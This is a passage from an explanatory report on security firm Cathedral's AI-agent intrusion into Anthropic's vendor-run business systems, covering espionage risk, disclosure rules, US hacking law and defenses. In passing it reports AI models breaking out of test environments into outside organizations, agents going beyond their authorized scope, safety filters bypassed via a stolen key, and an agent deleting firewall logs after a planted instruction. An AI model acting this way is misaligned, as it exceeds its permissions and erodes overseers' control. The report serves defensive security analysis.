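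The argument is that Chinese hackers could get in the same way and that what they found would help China. The first claim is hard to dispute. A state's hackers can keep trying for months, have no testing rules to follow and would not report what they found. At least one group linked to the Chinese state already knows how to use AI agents, as the 2025 espionage operation with Claude showed. However, "a bunch of kids" understates Cathedral's abilities, given its funding and its founders' time in government.

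The second part depends on what the hackers would find. Nobody can train a model on a list of sales contacts, so the official's fear would require useful material in the Slack messages or meeting transcripts, or another route that Cathedral did not report.

A case at OpenAI suggests that meeting transcripts might be valuable to spies. The engineer accused of planting a recording device in a conference room there is a Saudi national who was allegedly in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Yildirim reports that the FBI is exploring whether the engineer meant to offer stolen information to the Saudi government. If so, someone thought executives' conversations were worth the risk of prison. A meeting transcript contains the same sort of material, and an intruder can copy it without entering the building. So far this is only an accusation, and the case has no known connection to Anthropic.

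Jacob Coxon's criticism of Slack supports the espionage argument less than the coverage suggests. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and resigned from Anthropic on September 8. 凤凰网 reports that Coxon's complaints included Anthropic's reliance on conventional business software. In the resignation thread, Coxon called joining the race to superintelligence a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack." The rest of the thread is about the race between labs and possible agreements to slow it down.

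In that context, Slack refers to a small group of people at one company deciding something that affects everyone. Coxon's objection would apply equally however secure Anthropic's chat software was. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report on the resignation, doesn't mention business software either. Coxon may have criticized the software elsewhere, but these posts give Cathedral's case little support. They are relevant only indirectly, because if decisions this important are made in a chat service, anyone who can read the chat learns about them early.

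Anthropic replied that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security, and so far that is convincing with regard to the weights. Nobody has described a way to reach them, and the controls that Anthropic listed in 2024 would make it difficult. Under those plans, an employee gets only temporary access to the weights, and has to give a reason, use a physical authentication device and get a colleague's approval. An intruder who found that employee's password in a chat message would still need the device and the approval. The list was non-binding, but Anthropic said at the time that many of the measures were already in place.

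The reply is weaker on research secrets. Anthropic knows or could find out what the exposed messages contained, but it has not said. If they were mostly about meeting times, it could say so without revealing anything sensitive.

### What the security standards protect

Anthropic's published security commitments are mainly about protecting model weights, so the break-in could be serious without violating them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company applies a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, to its most powerful models. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these are meant to make the models harder to misuse and to keep anyone from illicitly obtaining the weights.

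The policy recommends that AI developers take precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, "such as centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates." These controls are meant to keep applications from providing a way to the weights, so a sales tool that leaked only sales records would not count as a failure of the controls.

For more dangerous models, the policy refers to a scale that RAND, an American research organization, designed for protecting model weights. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with level 4 for developers whose models could replace scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons, or could dramatically speed up AI research. It has warned investors that its own models may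 soon do the latter.

But level 4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to such recommendations alone. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, Anthropic expresses the more modest hope that current measures protect the weights against "most attackers". Despite their quarrel, Anthropic and the alarmed official both think a determined state is a threat to AI companies, and Anthropic does not promise it could keep one out.

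Neither the policy nor RAND's scale sets a standard for protecting salary records or sales calls. The 2024 list of controls comes closer, but most of its 17 items would have done little about a flaw in a product that a vendor runs. One is an inventory of the software used to develop and deploy models, which would leave out the payroll tool. Another allows only approved programs to run on employees' computers, but people use most business software in a browser without installing it. A third scans outside code before Anthropic's developers use it, but they don't handle the code in a vendor's product. The items on central logs and on limiting access to sensitive data by role are more relevant.

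This means that an outsider can't use Anthropic's safety commitments to judge whether the October access broke a promise. The business systems may still have had protection. The policy says it is not meant to be comprehensive, and the 2024 list mentions ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security across a whole organization.

Separating business data from model weights makes sense only if the data is of little use for stealing the weights. HR data, however, could help a spy agency find an insider to steal them. Since May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders and employees who work for a foreign state from the threats it covers. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from a trick that gets around the safeguards. That may be right about the risk of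 biological weapons, but a spy agency needs only one insider. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to check them for problems, including worrying behavior by staff.

The roadmap also gives Cathedral a good argument. It says that security "is fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", and the weakest link anyone found in October was a vendor's product. The roadmap sets a target of July 2027 for a wide effort to harden internal systems. Anthropic updated the page on October 19, a week before the Post's article, adding goals for the physical security of data centers and for platform security. The public version doesn't mention vendors' business software, though Anthropic has removed some details from it for security reasons. The weakness in the vendor's product would matter for the weights only if the product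 was connected, even indirectly, to the systems that hold them.

### The facts that would settle it

The harm depends mostly on what the exposed messages contain. A dozen messages describing training methods could be more useful to a rival lab than ten thousand about travel bookings. Someone could sort the messages into rough groups and publish the totals without revealing any of them. Even the names and purposes of the channels would help in judging the harm, because a channel for planning a product launch and one for debugging a training run carry very different risks.

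Much of the potential harm depends on how many records a thief could have copied, rather than how many Cathedral opened. If Cathedral's agents could open only one person's job offer, Anthropic has a problem with one person, but if they could open every offer since 2021, it has to worry about its whole workforce. The same applies to customers' contacts.

It is hard to tell whether Cathedral could have used this access to gain more, because neither company has said whether it could post messages or only read them. An intruder who can only read messages has to search them for passwords, while one who can also post can ask for passwords in a channel where colleagues trust what they read.

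"Further" also includes places short of the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They ran models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. For about two weeks that model was available through the key without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but by then the path had been open for several weeks. (This may be the same incident as the Discord group's access to Mythos that month.)

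In that case, outsiders used one of Anthropic's most powerful models with some of the safeguards off, even though nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. Anthropic's assurances about Cathedral would all be true of a similar case. No account suggests that Cathedral found such a key, but Anthropic could search the exposed messages for any keys that worked at the time.

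## Whether Cathedral kept to the rules of security research

Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules of the program it was testing under, while Cathedral says it followed best practice. No public document settles the matter, because neither company has released the logs or the report that Cathedral filed with Anthropic.

The outlets also differ on the complaint itself. In Yildirim's version, Cathedral broke the rules by failing to disclose the full extent of its activity. 凤凰网 lists two complaints, that Cathedral did not fully follow the rules and that it did not truthfully disclose everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. The second version allows for other violations, such as testing software that was off limits, and fits the remark by Anthropic's Logan Graham that the approach was "out of scope".

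Whether Cathedral had permission, whether it reported responsibly and whether its findings are true are three separate questions. A researcher can break in without permission and still report the flaw responsibly, and a tester with full permission can write a report full of mistakes.

### Anthropic's published rules

A company that invites outside testing usually publishes a scope, which is a list of the systems researchers may test. It also limits the methods they may use and the data they may look at, and explains what to report and when they may publish. It offers a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to the rules.

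The outlets use two names for Anthropic's program, but by October only one program was open on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programs for many companies. Anthropic (2026) announced there on May 7 that its unpaid disclosure program had stopped taking reports and moved to its bug bounty, which pays. No outlet reports whether Anthropic paid Cathedral.

The bounty's rules are dated May 7, 2026. Anthropic may have revised them before October, and if so, the version in force when Cathedral reported would apply.

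| Subject | Anthropic's rule in May 2026 | What is public about Cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Researchers must add their HackerOne name to every request | Nothing |
| Methods | No attacks on other people's accounts, no tricking employees, no tools that create heavy traffic | It used AI agents and several flaws in third-party software |
| Proof | A working demonstration that goes no further than "minimally required" | It says it kept data access to an absolute minimum |
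| Messages | No access to their content "unless such access is inadvertent" | Its draft mentions Slack messages about advanced models |
| Data | No downloading or keeping it, and a duty to report accidental access | Anthropic says it did not disclose all its activity |
| Publication | No disclosure to outsiders before Anthropic confirms in writing | Officials, a newspaper and an outside reviewer saw the draft |

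If Anthropic applied some of these rules literally, almost every researcher would break them. For example, researchers must test for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting flaws. Cathedral reportedly also wanted to draw attention to security at AI labs, but most bounty hunters have a second purpose too, which is to earn money.

Scope is the harder problem for Cathedral. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 14, 2025 excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain." The closed program on HackerOne had the same exclusion, but the bounty's rules of May 7 don't contain it.

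This doesn't mean that Anthropic had opened its vendors' products to testing. HackerOne programs list eligible systems separately from their conduct rules, as pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) describes, so the list could exclude those products. But Cathedral could point to the bounty's discretionary $100 for flaws that third parties fix with Anthropic's coordination. Anthropic evidently expected some reports about other companies' code, though it may have had in mind a shared software library inside one of its own products, which is very different from a vendor's sales database.

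A researcher who read only the bounty page could have missed the exclusion, but in June 2026 the file on Anthropic's website that tells researchers where to report flaws linked to both the bounty's submission form and the older policy. Anthropic also gives an email address for questions about what its rules allow. No outlet reports that Cathedral wrote to it, though the company had $160 million in funding and therefore the resources to ask.

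### Permission to test a vendor's software

Even a bounty that listed every vendor's product could not have given Cathedral full permission. An invented case shows why.

A bakery chain runs a bug bounty. It plans its staff's shifts with an online tool from a vendor that has never invited anyone to test it. A researcher signs up for a free trial of the tool and notices that the web address of each schedule ends in a number. Changing the number brings up another company's schedule. The researcher keeps trying numbers until the bakery's schedule appears, with hourly wages, and then reports the flaw to the bakery.

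The bakery can forgive some of this, because the wages are in its own records and it can promise not to sue over them. But the server belongs to the vendor and also holds the schedules of a dental practice and a school, which the researcher opened before reaching the bakery's. Neither the practice nor the school had invited any researcher. The vendor sees a trial customer reading other customers' records and might reasonably call the police.

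The researcher could instead have opened two trial accounts, put a made-up schedule in one and read it from the other. That would still be a test without the vendor's permission, but it wouldn't expose any stranger's data, and the vendor would learn all it needs to know. The bakery is less likely to reward this test, though, because it doesn't show that anybody could read the bakery's wages. A bounty that requires a working demonstration can therefore lead researchers to go further into a vendor's system than they need to.

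If the vendor's code works properly but a manager at the bakery has made the schedule visible to anyone with the link, the bakery's permission matters much more. The mistake is then in the bakery's own account, and someone who opens the link sees only the bakery's data. The vendor's terms of use might still forbid testing.

The Cathedral case looks more like the one with the changed number, because the vendors had to repair their products. That doesn't prove Cathedral acted without permission. Many software companies run their own bounties, and some let customers test without asking first. Amazon Web Services, for instance, allows this for customers' own use of certain services. If the vendors in this case had similar terms, Cathedral may have had their permission, whatever Anthropic's rules were. Outsiders can't check this while the vendors' names are secret.

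Anthropic sets itself a similar limit when it looks for flaws in other companies' products. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorization for the research. The Claude models that broke into outside organizations during Anthropic's tests had no such authorization, but Anthropic hadn't meant them to leave the simulation.

Cathedral could reply that a test misses the easiest way in if it stops at these boundaries, and that is a good reason for companies and vendors to arrange tests together. But a tester should still ask the vendor first, because the vendor's other customers share the risk if an agent breaks something.

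### The legal position in the US

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. The act doesn't define "without authorization", so courts have had to decide whose permission counts.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California and other western states considered a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. Users had given the site's operator, Power, access to their Facebook accounts. The court held that Power could at first have reasonably thought its users' permission was enough, but that it broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. By analogy, a customer's invitation might provide some authorization until the vendor objects. But Power used its users'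 accounts with their consent, while Cathedral exploited flaws, so Cathedral's defense is probably weaker than Power's.

The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who took money to look up a license plate had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. An incomplete report to Anthropic is therefore unlikely, by itself, to be a crime under the act. Getting past a barrier on a vendor's server is much closer to what the act forbids.

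In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must test in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to improve the safety of the kind of product they tested or of its users. The policy does not require the owner's permission, so it could protect someone who tested a vendor's product without asking. A business interest in the results does not obviously disqualify a researcher, but using a flaw to extort money does.

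This protection is limited because the department can change its policy, and the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private companies. California has its own computer crime law. A vendor could also sue under the federal act if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating. At $250 an hour, 20 hours of investigation would cost that much.

Anthropic's safe harbor can't prevent such a suit, because it binds only Anthropic. It also applies only if Anthropic decides, in its "sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Anthropic, which accuses Cathedral of breaking those rules, therefore also decides whether Cathedral keeps its protection. No outlet reports that Anthropic has threatened to sue.

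Some organizations do more than promise not to sue. Nordic Institute's *Safe Harbor* declares that research under its policy is "authorized in view of any applicable anti-hacking laws", and says the institute will not support legal action over accidental violations. A researcher can show that declaration to a prosecutor, whereas a promise not to sue leaves open whether the access was lawful.

HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a standard text, likewise treats good-faith research as authorized. HackerOne's record for Anthropic's closed program lists this protection as active, but its May 7 record for the bounty leaves that field blank. A careful tester would have asked about the blank, although it doesn't mean the protection was refused.

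In January 2026 HackerOne added a safe harbor for AI research, which covers people who test AI systems, for example by trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. It would not cover someone who uses AI agents to test ordinary sales software, and the field for it is also blank in the records for both of Anthropic's programs.

### What Cathedral reported

By its own account, Cathedral did the most important thing right by telling Anthropic and the vendors first.

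The charge that Cathedral left things out is hard to assess because Anthropic has not said publicly what kind of omission it means, or whether Cathedral left something out after Anthropic had asked about it. The May rules require researchers to explain how to reproduce the flaw and to report any data they accessed by accident, but not to list everything they did. Cathedral would have broken an important rule if it left out a set of records that its agents had opened, but not if it left out a few hundred failed requests.

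Cathedral's defense also does not fully show that it followed the rules. Researchers may exploit a flaw as far as they need to prove it exists, but they may not deliberately read any messages, so keeping that reading to a minimum is still a violation. It is unclear how Cathedral knew that the Slack messages concerned advanced AI models. It might have learned this from channel names, or from one message that appeared unexpectedly on a test page. But if someone at Cathedral opened several messages to see whether they were interesting, it would be hard to call that inadvertent.

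The coverage has mostly ignored whether Cathedral followed the rule on publication. Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose even the existence of a flaw to third parties without its written permission. Telling the vendors was presumably fine, because Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other organizations. But the draft also reached government officials and the Post. If Cathedral gave it to them without Anthropic's permission, it broke the rule. If an official passed it to the Post, Cathedral may not have intended the publicity. No outlet reports how the Post got the draft or whether Anthropic had agreed to its release.

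The timing was quick but not reckless. Cathedral says it reported the flaws in October, so at most 25 days passed before the Post's article. Anthropic's policy at the time was to wait 90 days before publishing flaws it had found in other people's software. On November 16, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut that to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The article came out sooner than even the new policy would allow, but the vendors had already confirmed their repairs and no technical details became public.

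### Responsibility for an agent's actions

Anthropic's rules apply to researchers whatever tools they use. The rules do not ban AI agents, but they require researchers to check each flaw themselves, and Anthropic warns that it may close false or theoretical reports written by AI.

An agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so the people who run it have to answer for what it does. The harder legal question is intent, because the federal act covers intentional access. If Cathedral told an agent to stay on Anthropic's own systems and it moved onto a vendor's server, Cathedral could argue that nobody there intended it. That argument would weaken the longer the staff could see where the agent was and let it continue.

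An agent that checks only a page's web address can go out of scope without noticing, because a vendor may run a login page that has an Anthropic address, and the 2025 policy excludes such pages. A written instruction to be careful may not prevent this. It is safer to send all of the agent's traffic through a separate program that blocks any destination a person hasn't approved. pwnkit, which makes an AI testing tool, points out that an agent on a bounty has to find a bug, satisfy a written conduct policy, and avoid spoiling the program for the next researcher.

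Whether the agents or a person chose the vendors, Cathedral kept and reported the results, so it can't easily blame its software for the change of target.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in the summer, when it took responsibility for break-ins by its own models. It attributed them partly to the models' behavior and partly to faulty security, as Kobie reported in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026), and it changed both its training and its security before testing resumed. Separating the two is sensible, because a model's behavior can help explain an intrusion without excusing the company that ran it.

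Agents also make the limits on data harder to follow. A person who comes across a private message can stop reading, but an agent takes in the whole page, and its log may keep a copy. If another company hosts the model, the message has also been sent to that company. An agent working normally could therefore break the rules against keeping data and sharing it with outsiders.

A researcher accused of leaving things out needs a full log, but a full log can contain private content. One solution is to record the time, destination and size of every response and replace the private content with a placeholder. The researcher could then give the log to the company and delete any remaining data once both sides agree on what happened.

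The number of requests is also a problem. Ten agents that each send one request every two seconds for 12 hours would make 216,000 requests, more than anyone would write up by hand or anyone at Anthropic would want to read. An honest team could easily leave out something important because nobody had noticed it.

A researcher can at least prove that a log hasn't changed since a certain date. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. Before telling the maintainer, it publishes only a date and a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, so anyone who later sees the file can check that it is the original. If Cathedral had published a hash of its log on the day of the test, it could now show that it hadn't edited the log after the quarrel began.

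A hash can't show that the log was complete to begin with. Someone who ran eleven agents and logged ten would still get a valid hash. To catch that, Anthropic and the vendors would have to compare the log with their own records. The rules require researchers to put their HackerOne name on each request, so Anthropic can count the labeled requests and check whether the log contains them all. But a tester who wanted to hide requests could leave off the label, and many of the relevant requests went to the vendors' servers.

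### Whether the findings are true

Cathedral's main finding is true whether or not it broke the rules, because Anthropic has confirmed the access. Anthropic's objection that the test was out of scope is a fair criticism of Cathedral, but it gives Anthropic's customers no reason to feel safer.

Cathedral's conduct matters more for claims that only Cathedral can vouch for, such as the 12-hour figure. If Cathedral gave Anthropic an incomplete report, readers have reason to wonder what it left out of the draft.

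The accusation is also awkward for Anthropic, because it implies that Cathedral understated the intrusion, while Anthropic also complains that Cathedral exaggerated. The two complaints are compatible if the missing items were failed attempts or harmless lookups, or if Anthropic thinks only the national security claims went too far. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing a short list of what Cathedral left out.

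## How companies can defend business systems against AI agents

A company can defend its business systems by fixing flaws faster, limiting what each application can reach, catching intruders sooner, or using AI agents of its own. Most companies should probably start with the limits, because they can work even when nobody knows about the flaw and the intruder goes unnoticed for days. A company can also set many of them without waiting for a vendor. But they cause the most daily annoyance, which may be why companies put them off.

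The best figures on attacks come from firms that investigate break-ins, and they mostly describe 2025. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of such investigations. Mandiant blamed most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organizational failures, and did not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. The UK's cyber agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, so today's attackers may well be faster than these figures suggest.

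### Fixing flaws faster

Fixing the vulnerability is the only one of the four approaches that removes it. When the vendor runs the software, the fix protects even customers who have never thought about security.

Attackers often start using a flaw before a fix is released. Google's researchers track the average time from the release of a fix to the first attacks on the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the latest figure at about minus 7 days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the fix. The average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and a few that they used months early can lower it a lot. Still, a company that installed every fix on the day it came out would have been too late for many of these flaws.

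Most companies are much slower than that. Help Net Security reports Verizon's finding that organizations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32 the year before. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which should be the most urgent to fix. The 13,000 organizations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list, down from 38%. Verizon blames the number of new flaws.

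AI could make this problem worse before it helps, because it makes flaws so easy to find that the list grows faster than people can work through it. The co-founder of Alt Security, which found the flaws in MCP software, told Matthews that AI's effectiveness at finding flaws was itself a concern.

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. Verizon says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Comparing versions is harder when software runs only on the vendor's servers, because outsiders don't get a copy of the code.

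A vendor can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to 1% of its customers, waiting an hour for complaints, and then sending it to everyone else. Mandiant recommends staggered schedules of this kind for network equipment. They address the usual objection to faster patching, which is that rushed updates break things. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and closing shops. Delaying an update by an hour or even a day matters little compared with a median of 43 days.

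Even perfect patching would not prevent most intrusions. Mandiant traced 32% of the intrusions it investigated to exploited flaws, and Verizon traced 31% of breaches to them. Many of the others began with a stolen password or a phone call from someone posing as an employee.

### Limiting what each application can reach

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The administrator in the transcription-tool example did not do this. If an intruder takes over a tool, narrow permissions limit the damage, no matter which flaw the intruder used.

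A company can't limit connections it doesn't know about, so the first step is to list them all. The list should show who approved each connection, when it was last used, and what the connected application can read or change. Mandiant warns that ordinary inventories of equipment and software often miss cloud applications, and recommends tools that search for them. The company can remove unused connections immediately, since each one adds risk.

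The list of connected applications stays short only if employees stop adding to it. Mandiant recommends preventing them from connecting unverified applications on their own, which means somebody has to review each request. If a review takes two weeks, an impatient salesperson will paste the customer list into the new tool by hand, and the data will leave the company with no connection on record. Most requests should therefore get an answer the same day, with a longer review only for tools that request access to sensitive data.

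Short-lived access tokens limit how long a stolen credential is useful. The thieves in the Drift case used their stolen tokens for up to 12 days. If each token had expired after an hour and the thieves had been unable to renew it, they would have had to keep stealing new ones. Many applications, however, store a second credential that renews the first, and a thief who finds both can renew the token. An intruder who is still inside the vendor's systems can also steal the next token. Short lifetimes therefore help most after a single theft. They can also make an integration less reliable, because it stops working whenever a renewal fails.

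A company can hold its most sensitive discussions in a separate tool with no outside integrations, which protects them from flaws in the ordinary chat service or anything connected to it. But colleagues, old messages and the search box are all in the ordinary service, so people drift back to it. A company can probably keep people using the separate tool for a few subjects, such as unannounced deals or the details of how it trains a model, but not for everything that would be embarrassing if published.

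### Guidance for companies' own AI agents

Many companies are now connecting AI agents to their business systems. An assistant that reads email, searches files and updates sales records may have broader permissions than any older application.

On May 1, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance covers agents that a company deploys, not agents that attack it, but much of the advice applies to any integration. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished and a registry of approved agents, with no access for any agent that isn't on it. One of their examples of excessive permission is a calendar bot that can read all meeting data when it needs only the data of the person asking.

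They also describe an invented company that lets an agent handle purchasing, with broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Narrower permissions would have kept the intruder from using a minor tool to pay out the company's money.

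The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government and industry, is still working out how systems should recognize agents and decide what they may do. Executive Gov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls* describes a proposed project to demonstrate this. NIST took comments on the proposal until April 2. In later posts on NIST's website, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues for a strong identity foundation for AI agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers how to design the systems that manage those identities.

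On November 9, NIST (2026) also released a draft catalog of attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce the harm, with comments open until December 18. Companies can delete unused connections before the final versions are published.

### What a limit on reading does

Suppose an intruder's agents find a way into a company's sales database at hour 12 of their search, and the company cuts them off at hour 20. They have access for 8 hours, or 480 minutes. At 1,000 records a minute, they can copy

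480 × 1,000 = 480,000 records.

Now suppose the database lets the connected application read no more than 100 records an hour. In the same 8 hours, the agents can copy

8 × 100 = 800 records.

To get the same result with faster detection alone, the company would have to cut the agents off after 48 seconds.

| How long the access lasts | Records copied without a limit | Records copied at 100 an hour |
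|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60,000 | 100 |
| 8 hours | 480,000 | 800 |
| 14 days | 20.2 million | 33,600 |
| 122 days | 175.7 million | 292,800 |

The last two rows use the median detection times from Mandiant's 2025 cases, which were 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Few companies have 20 million sales records, so without a limit the intruder would have every record.

Limits still help when detection is slow because the loss depends on both how fast an intruder can copy records and how long the intruder has. A company learns how long the intruder had only afterward, but it can set the maximum speed in advance. With the limit in the example, each hour of delay lets the intruder copy another 100 records instead of 60,000.

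A limit on how much data can be read has to count records, because a single request can return thousands of them. It also has to apply to all of an intruder's credentials combined, or someone with 20 stolen tokens can read 20 times as much. The limit works only on requests that pass through it, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in the vendor's own code may be able to bypass it.

An hourly limit does little to protect small sets of records. At 100 records an hour, an intruder could read every salary at a 500-person company in five hours. Reading one record for each of Anthropic's roughly 11,900 largest customers would take about five days. An intruder can also start with the most valuable records, such as those of the 800 largest customers.

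Some ordinary work, such as a nightly backup, needs bulk access. The company has to make an exception for it, and the backup's token becomes the best one to steal. The company can reduce that risk by accepting the token only from one internet address, much as Okta did when thieves tried to use its Drift token.

### Catching intruders sooner

Good monitoring can stop an intrusion even if every other measure has failed, but detection often takes too long. Intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Companies are getting better at noticing intruders themselves, though. They were the first to find the evidence in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside party told them in 34%, and in the remaining 14% the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand money. These figures cover only break-ins serious enough for somebody to bring in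 Mandiant, so they leave out intruders that companies removed within an hour or never found.

Criminal groups often divide the work of an attack, with one group breaking in and another stealing the data or locking up the computers. In Mandiant's data, the median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The handover is now nearly automatic because the first group installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. The rest of the attack takes longer, but no security team can read an alert and respond within 22 seconds, so it can't leave the first small sign of an intruder until the next day.

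CISA has also issued guidance calling for faster containment of intrusions involving AI agents (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, December 3, 2026).

Kutscher recommends watching business software for unusual bulk reading and suspicious use of integration tokens. An application that normally adds 40 records a day and suddenly reads 40,000 deserves attention even if its token is valid. With automatic revocation, software cancels the token as soon as it detects activity like this.

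Automatic cutoffs can often be wrong even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose the software checks each of 40 applications once an hour and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. It makes 350,400 checks a year, so it wrongly cuts off an application about 350 times, or nearly once a day. If a real intrusion happens once every two years, there are about 700 false cutoffs for each correct one. Sales staff would soon demand that the company disable the cutoffs. An attacker who discovered the rule could also trigger it to disrupt the company's work.

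A better rule matches the response to the strength of the evidence. The software can slow the application down and alert a person when the signal is weak, and cancel the token only when the signal is strong. The joint guidance similarly recommends rules that automatically restrict an AI agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Canceling a token is fairly easy to undo, since an employee can approve the connection again.

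Anthropic faced this trade-off with its own users in August. According to *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026), the company began locking people out of their Claude accounts because malware had stolen their login sessions, which let a thief use an account without logging in. A lockout stops the thief but also keeps out the account's owner. That is reasonable when a session has been stolen, but a false alarm locks the owner out without protecting them from anything.

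Decoy records can provide a stronger signal. A company adds a few invented customers or employees to its databases and raises an alarm if anyone opens them. Since no one has a reason to do so, false alarms should be rare. Suppose a database has 10,000 records, 10 of which are decoys, and an intruder limited to 100 an hour reads 800 at random. Each decoy has a 92% chance of escaping notice, so the chance that the intruder opens at least one is

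1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57, or about 57%.

Without the limit, the intruder would read all 10,000 records in ten minutes. The alarm would go off, but the intruder would have the data before anyone could respond.

Reading a decoy record can set off an alarm, but some integrations in business software legitimately read every record. The alarm has to ignore those integrations, so it would not go off for a thief using one of their tokens. A fake password left in a chat message avoids this problem, because applications can read the message without setting off the alarm and only an intruder would try the password.

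Companies also need to keep their logs long enough to investigate intrusions that go unnoticed for months. Mandiant found that intruders using one kind of espionage malware had been inside networks for an average of 393 days before they were discovered, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Such a company may find an intruder but be unable to learn how they got in or what they took. It may then have to tell its customers to assume their data was stolen.

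### Using AI agents for defense

AI agents make it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws. A vendor has some advantages over an attacker because it can give its agents the source code and let them attack a copy of the product every night without worrying about setting off alarms.

OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face in July shows that such a search can find previously unknown flaws. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models got out of their test environment partly by exploiting one in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards for the test. If the vendor had run a similar search first, it might have found and fixed the flaw before the models could use it.

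Some evidence suggests that AI can also help with repairs. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and fix software flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models have become much better and cheaper since then. But planted flaws are an artificial test, and a repair that satisfies the judges may still break something for a customer.

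False reports take up much of the time that agents save. In the contest on the university network, nearly half of the findings from the weaker version of ARTEMIS were wrong. At that rate, a small vendor that receives 200 reports has to weed out roughly 90 false ones, which takes its engineers away from repairing the real flaws.

AI can also search logs that no person would have time to read, as Anthropic did with its test transcripts. But the company's first search missed an incident, so an AI search that finds no incidents doesn't prove there were none.

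There is less evidence on whether agents can catch and remove intruders in a working company. The Australian agency expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders but gives no measurements. It advises companies to begin with lower-risk uses, require human approval for high-impact actions, and make sure people can stop an agent and undo its actions.

The main drawback is that a defensive agent needs access to the systems it protects, which makes it a target too. An intruder could use a log entry to tell the agent that the strange activity is routine maintenance. The joint guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. Someone asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both, deleting the evidence. The agencies therefore recommend preventing agents from changing logs and requiring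 a person to approve any deletion.

Using an agent to monitor the HR system seems to conflict with the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One solution is to let the agent see who opened which record and when, but not what the record contains.

Human approval takes time, especially when an agent raises the alarm at three in the morning. In the sales database example, waiting 30 minutes for a person to decide would expose 30,000 records without a reading limit, but only 50 with one. A company with good limits can therefore keep a person in charge of the cutoff.

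### Which measures could have helped Anthropic

The vendors' names and the flaws are still secret, so it is impossible to say whether several of these measures would have helped in October.

| Measure | When it would have helped | Judgment on the public facts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic installing fixes faster | If the vendors had already released fixes | Probably no help, because Anthropic had to wait for the vendors' repairs |
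| Inventory of integrations | If the agents used a forgotten connection | Cannot tell |
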